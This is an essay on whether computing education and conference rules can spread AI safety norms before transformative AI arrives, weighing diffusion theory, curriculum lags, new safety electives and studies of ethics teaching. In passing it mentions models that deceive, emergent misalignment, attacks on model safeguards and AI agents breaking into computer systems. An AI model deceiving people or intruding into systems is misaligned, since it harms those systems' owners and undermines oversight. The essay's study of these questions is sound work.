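# Whether education can spread AI safety norms in time if transformative AI is near

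## The question, and why timing decides it

AI safety is the branch of research and engineering that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The technical part of the work is finding training methods that make systems behave as their makers intend. These methods protect people only if those who build AI make a habit of using them. One proposal is therefore to change what computer scientists learn at university and what their conferences require of papers, so that safe practice becomes standard in the profession.

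A student who starts a degree in 2026 will not decide how a company trains or releases a large model for many years, and some forecasters expect AI to transform the world well before then. The proposal's value therefore depends on whether changes in teaching or conference rules can influence the systems that companies build before those systems are so powerful that the changes come too late.

### Norms, channels and lags

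A norm is a shared expectation about how people should do their work, which colleagues back with approval or disapproval. Three norms would matter a good deal in AI. The first is that developers test a new model for dangerous capabilities before release, such as the ability to help a user break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. The second is that they let outsiders with no stake in the result evaluate the model. The third is that researchers state the limits of their findings, including which systems they tested, under what conditions, and where the method failed. Some people already do each of these things, but they are norms only to the extent that others feel they should do them too.

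A social norm differs from a good habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm provided they believe that others follow it and think it right to do so. Tooth brushing is not a norm in this sense, because people would brush whatever their neighbours did. Nor is an engineer following a norm if she tests models for dangerous capabilities only because she thinks it wise. A lecture might persuade her that testing is wise, but for her to follow a norm, she must also believe that her colleagues expect the tests. People often misjudge what their colleagues think. In one survey that the entry describes, every landlord questioned was willing to let a flat to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of their fellow landlords would. AI researchers could likewise favour outside evaluation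 privately while underestimating how many colleagues agree. If so, a public rule would change more than another lecture.

Norm diffusion is the spread of a norm from the people who first hold it to the rest of a profession. A norm reaches the people who build AI through channels, such as a course, a review rule or a respected colleague. Each channel has a lag, which is the time between a change in the channel and the resulting change in how people build systems.

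Lags can be very long even when the evidence is plain. Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983) retells the case of scurvy, once the worst killer of sailors. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice every day to the crew of the largest of his four ships. Most of them stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other three ships had died by the halfway point of the voyage. The British Navy did not adopt citrus juice until 1795, 194 years later, and scurvy then disappeared from its ships at once.

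The deadline in the comparison is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) collects four definitions, and the two most specific compare the expected change with the industrial revolution without settling what would make a change comparable. The philosopher Toby Ord offers more concrete markers in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026): AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the worldwide rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold as the one that matters most for planning, because people generally want their plans to pay off before it, and plans that mature afterwards are likely to be seriously disrupted. A timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, and is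 best given as a probability distribution because a single year doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is.

### Compliance, attitude and practice

Suppose a conference starts to require a paragraph on the limits of each paper. Authors who add one show compliance, meaning they visibly do what the rule requires. If some of them come to think that readers deserve such a paragraph, their attitude has changed. Practice changes when people build, test or release things differently, as when an author who had to list the untested conditions goes back and tests them. Each of these changes can happen without the others, and a study that measures one is easily mistaken for a study of another.

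People can change what they do with little conviction. Rogers describes a health worker named Nelida who spent two years urging housewives in the Peruvian village of Los Molinos to boil their drinking water. One woman, a social outsider, began doing so because she wanted Nelida's approval, without understanding the medical reason. People's behaviour can also differ from their attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a well-known 1934 report by Richard LaPiere, who found tolerant behaviour towards Chinese people in the United States at a time of widespread hostility to them. It also cites a 1969 study of discrimination in which people's beliefs about what society expected of them mattered more than their own opinions. A questionnaire showing that students care more about safety after a course is therefore weak evidence of what they will do at work, particularly if their employer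 expects something else.

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink separate the strength of a norm from behaviour so that they can study whether norms affect conduct. They could not do that if they counted conduct as proof of the norm. Their example is the United States, which kept using land mines in Korea while explaining why it had to. It would not have needed to justify itself without an emerging norm against the mines. Similarly, an AI company that apologises for releasing a model without outside evaluation would show that the norm had reached it, even though its practice had not changed.

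### Two accounts of how norms spread

Rogers defines diffusion as the process by which people communicate an innovation through certain channels, over time, among the members of a social system. The number of adopters usually climbs along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as few people remain to be won over. He sorts adopters into five groups by how far their date of adoption lies from the average:

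| Group | Share of all adopters |
|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% |
| Early adopters | 13.5% |
| Early majority | 34% |
| Late majority | 34% |
| Laggards | 16% |

These shares come from cutting a normal (bell-shaped) curve at fixed distances from its mean, so they only label groups of adopters and don't predict how fast a given idea will spread. Rogers also claims that the take-off comes somewhere between 10 and 25 per cent adoption, when people start to hear about the idea from peers who already use it, and that the spread is probably impossible to stop after that. Early adopters do most to bring this about because others ask them for advice, while innovators often lack that standing. Nelida persuaded only 11 of about 200 families, partly, Rogers thinks, because she concentrated on the outsider and on another woman whom the villagers thought sickly, instead of on women whose opinion counted.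 A safety syllabus for first-year students risks the same mistake, since few people in the profession ask them for advice.

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a three-stage life cycle for norms among states. In the first stage, emergence, committed campaigners called norm entrepreneurs persuade an initial group to adopt the norm. Once enough members have joined, the norm cascades, and the rest adopt it quickly because they want to look legitimate, belong and be well thought of. In the last stage, internalisation, people follow the norm without thinking about it. Women's suffrage fits the pattern well. Finnemore and Sikkink start the count at the Seneca Falls meeting of 1848. Twenty states had adopted women's suffrage by 1930, more than eighty years later, and some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years.

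They suggest that the tipping point rarely comes before a third of the members have joined, but they call this tentative and concede that scholars had no theory of when or why a norm tips, and many norms never do. It also matters who joins. A country that neither made nor used land mines added little to the ban, but the support of France and Britain, which made them, may have helped set off the cascade. In AI, the nearest equivalent to those two countries is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. If every university laboratory accepted a norm of outside evaluation but no frontier developer did, the norm would miss most of its purpose.

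Professional training enters this account mainly at the end. Finnemore and Sikkink write that professions teach their members to value certain things above others, as medical schools teach doctors to value life, and so make an accepted norm habitual. If AI safety norms are still emerging, a course has little settled practice to pass on, and the teacher is closer to a campaigner than to an instructor. The sequence is not strict, though, and people with a particular training can also help a norm at its beginning. In the clean-up of the Mediterranean, ecologists got their norms adopted partly by persuading governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists.

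### The case for education

Most people who design AI systems have studied computing or a related subject, and much of the research goes through a few conferences. A required course or a rule for submissions therefore reaches people who would never attend a safety workshop. Universities also give a subject credibility. *The Role of Academia in AI Safety*, a post by an advocate of making AI safety a respected academic field, concedes that academia is bureaucratic and slow, but argues that it is also how the world tells knowledge from quackery. On that view, once outside evaluation is part of what counts as sound work, an engineer who asks for it no longer has to justify the request from scratch.

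What people learn early may also last. The best example in Finnemore and Sikkink is the World Bank, where many staff economists resisted norms about fighting poverty and meeting basic needs because nobody could quantify many of the costs and benefits, and such projects did not count as good economics. Their training was still shaping their decisions long after they finished it. But they also worked among other economists, who presumably rewarded the same way of thinking, so the case doesn't show how much of their resistance came from their training and how much from their workplace.

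Other evidence suggests that the workplace matters a great deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people pick up new norms fairly easily when they change roles, for instance from student to faculty member. It cites this as evidence against the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that people absorb norms through long socialisation until the norms become part of their personality, which implies that norms change slowly. If norms change easily with roles, a graduate who arrives at a company with careful habits may drop them, but a senior engineer who never took a safety course could also learn them at work.

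The case for education also assumes that norms can restrain companies with a great deal of money at stake. Ord, interviewed by the podcast host Robert Wiblin, objects to analysts who assume that companies will follow their incentives, and points out that societies have formed strong norms against things they are able to do. He would like a norm against research that makes the written-out reasoning of AI models illegible to people in exchange for better performance. Past norms of this kind show that such restraint is possible, but not that it can form in a few years.

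### The objection

The objection to relying on education runs in four steps:

1. Courses mainly change newcomers to the profession.
2. Newcomers need years to reach the posts from which people control design decisions.
3. Transformative AI may arrive before they get there.
4. So education changes little that matters.

Chris Leong's *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* (2022) puts illustrative numbers on a version of this argument. In his example, an organiser of a local safety group needs two years to develop good activities, two to scale them up and five to run them. The members then need five years to become capable researchers and spend five more doing useful research. Leong concluded that organisers should start sooner. The total of nineteen years, however, runs until the group has delivered all its benefits, and on the same figures someone who joined at the end of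 the second year would be a capable researcher by the end of the seventh. Leong was also writing about recruits to safety research. Adopting a norm requires less of each person, since an engineer can learn to expect outside evaluation without changing career.

A blunter reply to his post came from Thomas Woodside, who wrote that if artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) were five years away, he would expect recruitment among undergraduates "to not matter at all". He added that talking to executives, policymakers and existing machine-learning researchers would have a different timeline. This exception leaves open how quickly a norm could spread among people who already hold the relevant jobs.

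Rogers found little support for the belief, which Leong shares, that the young are easier to persuade. That belief is partly why the idea that courses mainly change newcomers is appealing. Of 228 studies on age and early adoption, about half found no relationship, 33 per cent found that earlier adopters were older, and 19 per cent found that they were younger. Much of this research concerns farmers, so it is only indirect evidence about programmers. Studies that compare students and working professionals before and after instruction are a better test. The argument for conference rules doesn't depend on whether newcomers are easier to change, because the rules bind a professor with thirty years of publications as much as a doctoral student.

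Records of education, hiring and promotion can show how many years newcomers need to reach senior positions, and turnover figures can show how fast they replace the people already there. But the step also assumes that only senior practitioners matter, meaning the researchers, engineers and managers who decide how a company trains, tests or releases a system. Junior staff write much of the code for those tests, and some of them will notice when a test is missing, though whether anyone listens to them depends on the company.

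Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive vary widely. Ord gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years and puts his median at 2038. Given this uncertainty, the possibility that education will come too late lowers its expected value but doesn't reduce it to zero. The argument that education will come too late also assumes that it works only through students who rise slowly to senior posts. Evidence about review rules, respected researchers, company policies and engineering tools tests that assumption, since any of these could spread a norm to people who make design decisions now.

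## From a new course to a senior practitioner: the lag stage by stage

The lag should be counted from the decision to teach something new, because somebody has to write a course and a department has to adopt it before any student can take it. If a group of professors decided today that computing students should learn to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, the lag would run from today until someone who learned this in the course was a senior practitioner at a frontier developer.

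### Revising the guidelines

The nearest thing to a national computing curriculum in the United States is a set of guidelines that professional societies publish about once a decade. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society issued the CS2013 edition in 2013. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) joined them for the next, CS2023, which they endorsed in early 2024. CS2013 gave AI no hours in Tier 1, the material that every degree was supposed to cover, while CS2023 made a substantial amount of AI compulsory, according to *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a white paper from two workshops in Singapore. AI was therefore missing from the required minimum throughout the decade in which neural networks came to dominate the field.

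With ten years between editions, a new proposal waits about five years on average if proposals arrive at random. The wait ranges from almost nothing, for a proposal that arrives just before an edition closes, to the full decade for one that arrives just after. If the next edition keeps to the same interval, someone who starts arguing in 2026 for dangerous-capability testing in the compulsory minimum would have to wait until about 2033.

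Departments can act before the guidelines are updated. Carnegie Mellon opened the first undergraduate AI degree in the United States in 2018, five years before CS2023. Observer's *As A.I. Majors Grow, Universities Race to Keep Curricula Relevant* (2026) reports that at least 70 American colleges have an AI major, up from five colleges five years earlier. So the guidelines mainly determine the timing for departments that lack the staff or the inclination to act earlier.

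### Getting a change into a department

Many departments do lack the staff. The Computing Research Association, a North American body, surveyed 149 large computing departments, and 56 replied. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 per cent of those 56 did not require an AI course for their general computing degree, and only 34 per cent offered more than two distinct undergraduate AI courses in 2023–24. The survey came too early to show whether departments followed CS2023, which had barely appeared, but it does show how much AI they were teaching after ten years under the old guidelines.

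When asked what stopped them from teaching more AI, 95 per cent of respondents named a shortage of people to teach it as the main obstacle. The shortage is presumably worse for AI safety, which is a smaller and younger subject. In the same project, 202 experts discussed AI teaching at 32 round tables. They complained that existing staff have little time to retrain, and that revising curricula and creating new programmes is also a heavy burden.

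A careful revision can take years. The computer science department at the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC) is rebuilding its introductory teaching with a $1 million grant from the National Science Foundation, and UIC (2026) says the work will take five years. The main track gradually brings generative AI into a sequence of four programming courses. Students see some changes before the full revision is finished, since new options opened to those entering in autumn 2026.

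Students on UIC's new track learn to program with AI tools, which is a different skill from testing a model for dangerous capabilities. At the basic level of the degree, the department encourages students to take AI courses but doesn't require it. The university's announcement mentions the social and ethical implications of AI only when describing a new course for students outside computer science. A department can therefore spend five years and a million dollars on bringing AI into its curriculum and still graduate people who have never evaluated a model. According to the Singapore white paper, standard undergraduate curricula typically don't cover how to evaluate software with AI components that behave unpredictably, even as an elective topic. However, its contributors were already worried about the subject, and they based this claim on their own judgement rather than a count of syllabuses.

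Even an established course can lag behind the research in its field. In *The Education-Innovation Gap* (2022), the economists Barbara Biasi and Song Ma tried to measure this lag by comparing the text of 1.7 million university syllabuses with that of 20 million academic articles. The gap is a syllabus's similarity to older articles divided by its similarity to recent ones, so it rises as a course falls further behind. It varied greatly between courses, and was smaller at selective and well-funded universities and in courses whose teachers were active researchers.

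The gap is a ratio, so it can't be added to a total in years, but it does suggest where a new safety norm would enter teaching first. A teacher who follows the research can change a course quickly. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania told Observer that he had replaced about 40 per cent of his course on language processing in one academic year to keep up with large language models. A department that can't find anyone to teach a second AI course won't make changes like that.

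### From the classroom to a design decision

A required programming course usually falls in the first year of a four-year degree, so about three years pass between the course and graduation. For students who go on to a doctorate in mathematics or computing, the median time from starting graduate school to finishing is roughly six to seven years, according to the annual US Survey of Earned Doctorates. But doctoral students publish papers and help teach undergraduates, so they can pass on a norm long before they take charge of a model.

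Computing graduates used to find jobs quickly, but hiring may now be taking longer. Recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering have some of the highest unemployment rates of any subject, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures cited by Observer. Callison-Burch said many undergraduates fear that AI agents can now do the entry-level jobs they would once have had at a large technology company. The Singapore white paper also describes fewer junior posts, but leaves open how much of the decline is due to AI and how much to higher interest rates or overhiring during the pandemic.

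Engineers have traditionally learned enough in junior posts to be trusted with larger decisions. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* argues that AI tools are disrupting this apprenticeship by taking over its typical tasks, such as fixing simple bugs and writing tests. If so, fewer graduates will get junior posts, and those who do may advance more slowly. But if new engineers spend their first months checking what an AI system has produced, a course on how to evaluate such work well would be useful sooner.

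There is little data on the last stage, the time from a first job to real authority over design. Frontier developers don't publish how much experience their staff had when they first took charge of a training run or a release decision, and job titles are a poor guide to who decides. Individuals can advance very quickly. John Schulman, who spoke to Harvard's AI safety class in October 2026, helped found OpenAI in 2015 before he had finished his doctorate. But few of today's graduates will have his chance to start at a company with no hierarchy to climb.

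Any figure for this stage is therefore an assumption. The totals below include three to eight years for someone who enters industry with a bachelor's degree, and one to five for someone with a doctorate, who has already run research projects and may start in a job with more freedom. Readers who think frontier developers promote people faster can use lower figures.

### An elective needs no committee

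Much of the delay so far comes from making a course compulsory. A professor who offers an elective can skip most of it, as Boaz Barak did with CS 2881R, a graduate course on AI safety at Harvard. In *Call for suggestions* (2025), a post on the online forum LessWrong, Barak wrote that he planned to teach the course in the autumn and was still unsure what to put in it. By late July he had published a list of topics and an entrance task. He gave the first lecture on 4 September 2025, about two months after he asked for suggestions, going by the dates in habryka's *CS 2881r* (2025), the forum's index of posts about the course.

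The syllabus for *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025) set out 13 sessions of nearly three hours each. They covered how companies train large language models, how attackers get round a model's safeguards, how developers write down the behaviour they want, why models sometimes deceive, and how researchers study what happens inside them. Other sessions dealt with the economy, military uses and the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. Speakers came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, so students heard from some of the people who build frontier models. In the course evaluation, one student praised Barak for assigning papers that had come out the same week. Probably few syllabuses in Biasi and Ma's collection were as close to current research.

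Barak set demanding entry requirements. He asked applicants to be familiar with proofs, probability, information theory and the basics of machine learning, and to program well enough to train a simple neural network. According to his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), applicants from Harvard and MIT also had to complete a task he called homework zero. It required them to reproduce a version of emergent misalignment, a result in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. Barak capped the class size, and completing the task didn't guarantee a place.

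Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that the interest form drew 274 responses and a later questionnaire went to 69 students. The official evaluation by Harvard (2025) lists 65 students. The course therefore had roughly one seat for every four people who had shown interest, although some of the 274 may never have attempted the entrance task.

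The students who got in reproduced one of five published safety results for a mid-term project, then wrote a paper of five to ten pages and presented a poster. The 32 who answered a workload question reported an average of five and a half hours a week outside class, or a little over a hundred hours in the term including lectures. Rinberg thinks academics are well placed to take papers that report a success and find out when the result fails and what the paper leaves out. This is close to the norm that researchers should state the limits of their findings, and students practise it when they reproduce other people's results.

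Barak also works part-time on alignment at OpenAI, a conflict of interest he disclosed on the syllabus and again in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025). His position made the course quicker to build and better connected, but may also have made it less critical. One student complained in the evaluation that the course treated the industry's current safety work "as gospel" and that recording almost every session discouraged controversy. A course like this passes on the companies' habits along with the subject. If a proposed norm goes further than those habits, as independent outside evaluation may, a teacher from within the industry can't be relied on to teach it.

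When the course returned in autumn 2026, its second week covered what models can do in cyber attacks, a topic that had no session of its own the year before (Barak, 2026). The students who wrote up the lectures included second-, third- and final-year undergraduates, as well as two students taking a joint degree in science and business, one of whom had worked at Meta as a machine-learning engineer. A mid-career student like that may return to industry already partway to a position of authority, so the lag could be much shorter than for a twenty-two-year-old.

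### Adding up the stages

The table adds up the stages for three people. The first two study the new material in a required first-year course, and one of them goes on to a doctorate. The third takes a new elective in the final year of a bachelor's degree. All figures are in years from the decision to teach the material.

| Stage | Required course, then industry | Required course, then doctorate | New elective in final year |
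|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for revised guidelines | 0–10 | 0–10 | 0 |
| Adoption by the department | 1–5 | 1–5 | 0 |
| Bachelor's degree (for the elective, design included) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Doctorate | 0 | 6–7 | 0 |
| Finding a job (assumed) | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Gaining authority over design (assumed) | 3–8 | 1–5 | 3–8 |
| **Total** | **7–27** | **11–31** | **4–10** |

The zero in the first row stands for a department that acts without waiting for new guidelines, as Carnegie Mellon did. The lower figure for adoption is also an assumption, and the upper figure comes from the Chicago plan. The one year for the elective is based on the Harvard timetable, in which a final-year student could graduate about eleven months after Barak asked for suggestions.

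In the slowest version of the first path, 15 of the 27 years pass before the student attends a class. Universities can account for more of the delay than careers do, although the objection is usually framed around graduates' slow rise. Replacing the required course with an elective removes most of the university delay. The remaining delay is largely the time graduates take to gain authority, the stage with the weakest data.

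The lag is even shorter for a doctoral student who takes the elective in the last year of the degree. Allowing a year for the course, up to a year to find a job and one to five years to gain authority, the total is two to seven years. Many of the new safety courses are open to doctoral students, who get to make design decisions soonest after taking them.

These totals measure how long a new course takes to produce one senior practitioner. They don't measure whether the course changes what that person does, or how many such people a company needs before its practices change.

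### How many students the electives reach

Safety electives have spread quickly. Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course shared between universities in 2026–27, refers students to lecture notes from similar courses at Toronto, Cornell and Harvard. *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (Wang, 2025) is a course at the University of California, San Diego, and *CS 690S* (Niekum, 2026) is one at the University of Massachusetts on aligning the behaviour of AI systems with human values. *AI Safety* (Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping, 2026) offered lectures and exercises to master's students at Tübingen in Germany in summer 2026.

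Demand seems to be rising as well. In October, Geller's *As frontier models go rogue, colleges beef up AI cybersecurity education* (2026), in the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, reported that student interest in AI safety was surging and that colleges were rushing to prepare people for new careers. A month later, Geller's *Cybersecurity education in the AI era* (2026) described colleges launching new curricula and businesses trying new ways to keep their employees alert. Both articles followed a summer of well-publicised incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems. Such news can evidently prompt some colleges to act sooner than a ten-year cycle of guidelines would.

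The number of students is still small. If each of the seven courses at Harvard, Toronto, Cornell, the Fields Academy, San Diego, Massachusetts and Tübingen took as many students as Harvard's 65, they would teach about 455 people a year. The 149 American departments that the Computing Research Association surveyed typically award more than 200 undergraduate computing degrees each, or at least 29,800 a year in total. The comparison is rough because some of the seven courses are in Canada and Germany, many of their students are graduate students, and other universities teach the subject too. But even five times as many courses of that size would teach less than a tenth as many people as those departments graduate each year.

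Larger classes are possible if the material is narrower. At the University of Texas at San Antonio, Nishant Vishwamitra leads a project with $500,000 from the National Science Foundation to teach students to find security flaws in AI-written code. Students work through eight laboratory exercises, carrying out attacks and defences in a closed environment where they can do no harm. Texas Public Radio's *New funding supports AI safety research and training at UT San Antonio* (2026) reports that the new project is expected to reach about 600 undergraduates and 400 graduate students a year, some fifteen times the Harvard class. The exercises concern the code that AI systems produce, so a student could complete all eight without asking whether a company should have released the system.

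Student groups can grow without a professor. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group that meets weekly in small sections and assigns no work between meetings. The format is easy to copy, but eight meetings give far less practice than the roughly hundred hours at Harvard.

The Harvard format is hard to expand. Rinberg spent a lot of time on the course and doubts it would have gone as well with only undergraduates, because the staff relied on students who wanted to learn and cared little about grades. He thinks a second university could manage without famous speakers and would need less effort once the structure exists. A grantmaker who replied to his post offered help with administrative costs. Funding could provide more teaching assistants fairly soon, but finding professors will take longer because many departments already lack people to teach ordinary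 AI.

Offering more courses does not guarantee that students learn to connect a design choice with its consequences. *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris, 2026) examined six courses on AI and its effects on society in detail. All six covered harms such as bias and surveillance, but some did not always trace the harm back to a specific choice about data, design or testing. The projects mostly left professional skills, such as weighing the interests of those affected, implicit, and teachers seldom assessed them explicitly. The study is unfinished and six courses are too few to generalise from, but an engineer deciding whether a model needs another test would need both to understand how that choice could lead to harm and to weigh the interests of those affected.

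Electives also draw the students who need them least. Chooi, Siwek and Wang wrote up Harvard's first lecture, and one of them was a final-year student who already helped run the university's AI safety group. In the official evaluation, 22 students listed the course being an elective as a reason for enrolling, while 14 said it met a degree requirement. Rinberg's summary of the students' feedback includes comments from some who said the course had confirmed an existing interest. A required course also reaches the indifferent majority, and a norm that depends on what colleagues expect of one another still needs their agreement.

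## What instruction changes in students and in working professionals

It takes four to ten years before students of a new elective make design decisions, and the course helps only if it changes those decisions. Most researchers who have tested ethics teaching measured what students said about ethics at the end of term. A few asked what students would do in an imagined case, and hardly anyone checked what students did later. Nearly all of these studies are about ethics in general, so they apply to AI safety courses only by analogy.

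### What students say after a course

Several prominent universities now teach computing ethics through short modules inside ordinary technical courses, an approach known as embedded ethics. At the University of Toronto, Diane Horton and colleagues studied two such modules in a second-level programming course. Their study is the earliest of three summarised in the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations*. The modules were about COVID contact-tracing software, and students had to argue for the viewpoint of an assigned group, such as health workers or people who cared most about privacy.

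Somerset's *Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'* summarises a study in which Horton and colleagues compared 217 students who had two ethics modules with 624 students in a different course that had none. Everyone answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them, for a maximum score of 42. The average rose from 28.1 to 32.4 among students who had the modules, and from 27.9 to 28.2 among the rest. The difference in gains, about four points, is more than half a standard deviation, which is a lot for two modules. But students were not assigned at random, and the two groups differed from the start. Women made up 38 per cent of the comparison group and 24 per cent of the group that had the modules.

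In a second study, the Toronto team found that more modules were not necessarily better, and that a modest number spread over a degree may be enough to keep students' attitudes up. If so, the approach would take little teaching time. A third study asked students who had been on work placements whether the modules had helped them with ethical situations there, and the results suggested that they had. These results rely on students' own accounts, and the team said the question needed further study.

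In *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, Kopec, Magnani and colleagues tested modules that took up no more than two class meetings at Northeastern University in Boston. They registered their hypotheses in advance and asked students, before and after the modules, to rate on a scale from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with several statements. Of 416 students enrolled, 189 gave usable answers both times.

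| Statement (shortened) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Any design choice the law permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need to engage with experts from several disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Before enrolling, I was confident I only wanted to major in computing | 3.63 | 3.71 |

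The last statement is a check, because it concerns the past and a module on ethics should not affect it. Agreement with it still rose by 0.08, the same amount as agreement that designers should consider moral implications. Only the changes on values in design and on the law were significantly larger than the change on the check. The modules may have had little room to raise agreement further, because 64 per cent of the students already agreed as strongly as the scale allowed that moral implications matter.

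Afterwards, students also tended to agree that the module had motivated them to address ethical concerns in their careers (average 4.03). They tended to disagree that it had made them better programmers (2.58), so they were probably not just flattering their teachers. But Kopec and colleagues had no comparison group, and they asked about motivation within two weeks of the last class. That motivation may not last into a first job, where students will be under pressure to deliver code.

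Neither questionnaire asked what students thought their colleagues would expect of them, which is the belief on which a norm depends in Bicchieri's account.

### Reading a code of ethics

Professional codes are one way to tell people what their colleagues expect. The Association for Computing Machinery describes its code as a basis for ethical decisions, and McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested that claim in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a questionnaire with 11 dilemmas, most of them drawn from questions programmers had posted online. Each participant imagined being the new lead developer at a company and chose between two actions, or said they were unsure.

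A random half of the participants read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The other half read that it rested on the ACM code, saw a summary of the code and could open the full text. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any of the 11 dilemmas, either among students or among professionals. Excluding the students who had barely looked at the code did not change this result.

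The two student groups had only 29 and 34 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what a document adds to a general appeal. McNamara and colleagues detected no additional effect. Studies of corporate codes in other fields have had mixed results.

One of the dilemmas resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected official tests and cut pollution only during them. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software, a significant difference from the students who did not mention it. This may mean that a vivid case influences students more than a list of principles, but the researchers did not choose which students knew about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already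 be more careful.

The professionals were no more careful than the students. The published counts imply that 42 of the 105 professionals (40 per cent) were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the 63 students (19 per cent). The two groups are not strictly comparable, because the students came from a single course and the professionals were paid participants recruited by a research firm. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who expects graduates to learn good habits from older colleagues.

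Software engineers at Volkswagen raised objections to the software with management but did not go to the authorities, and it shipped anyway. A course on recognising ethical problems would not have helped much, because the engineers apparently already knew the software was wrong. They lacked either the power to stop it or a safe way to report it outside the company.

### An ethics class that changed what students bought

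Until recently there was little reason to think that ethics classes affect conduct at all. In an earlier draft review, *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two datasets on students' donations to charity. Together they suggested no overall effect, though he thought them too limited to support a conclusion. The behavior of philosophy professors was also discouraging, since they are much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is wrong but report eating it about as often.

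*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports a controlled study of 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. One week, some discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and the others covered charitable giving. The meat groups read a ten-page article against eating meat, could also watch an eleven-minute video, and discussed the topic for fifty minutes. Cokelet and Singer expected these students to buy less meat afterwards, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

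About a week later, 43 per cent of the students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others. The study also collected 13,642 campus dining card receipts from 495 students. Contrary to Schwitzgebel's prediction, the share of meal-sized purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat groups, while it stayed at 52 per cent in the others.

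A separate test with free ten-dollar restaurant vouchers found no effect. Only a third of the students used them, and just 10 per cent of those in each group chose a meal without meat. For a follow-up study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer gave the same article to 730 students in three classes. A summary of the same title by Faunalytics, an animal-advocacy research group, reports that meat purchases again fell markedly, though this time the dining-card data covered only 113 students.

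So a single reading and an hour of discussion can change behaviour, at least for a while, but the conditions were unusually favourable. A student choosing lunch can act on an opinion the same day, without extra resources or anyone's permission. An engineer who wants another safety test needs time, computing power and probably a manager's consent. The receipts also end in December 2017, less than eight months after even the earliest discussion, whereas a student in a new elective may wait years before making a comparable decision at work.

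The person leading the discussion may have mattered as much as the article. All the teaching assistants who led the meat groups were vegetarians, and some told their students so. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27 per cent among one assistant's students to 59 per cent among another's. In the follow-up, students could pledge to avoid such meat for a day, and the share who pledged ranged from none to 81 per cent across discussion groups. The teaching assistants thought social pressure was a likely reason. If so, the class worked partly as a norm does, by showing students what the people around them approve of.

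The same format failed with charity. Students who read an argument that it is wrong to buy luxuries instead of giving the money away afterwards reported being less inclined to avoid luxuries than students in the meat groups. They may have resented the challenge or realised how much they would have to give up. A lesson on AI safety could provoke the same reaction if it asks students to turn down well-paid jobs, and perhaps a weaker one if it asks them to run one more test.

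### Where people train

The US National Institutes of Health has required courses on responsible research since 1989, and the National Science Foundation made them a formal requirement in 2009. The National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017) cites one reviewer who judged the effects weak but positive, and another who called the evidence on ethical decisions equivocal at best. Most evaluations measured knowledge or answers to sample cases, because misconduct is rare and hard to observe. Compliance was widespread, but after nearly three decades of required courses, little was known about whether conduct had improved.

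The National Academies describe a study in which instruction had negative effects, particularly when students concluded that ethical decisions can derail a career and that other researchers behave badly. In Bicchieri's terms, those students learned that the official rule was not the real norm. An AI course that dwells on companies that cut corners could have the same effect.

Melissa Anderson and colleagues (2007), in *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research*, compared courses with mentoring, using a 2002 survey answered by 1,479 early-career and 1,768 mid-career scientists with NIH funding. Among the early-career scientists, those who had received ethics training were more likely to admit problematic handling of data. Those whose mentors had discussed ethics and research with them, or supported them personally, had lower odds of problematic behaviour, but mentoring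 about money and professional survival was associated with higher odds. This suggests that mentors pass on whatever they think a young scientist needs, including how to get ahead.

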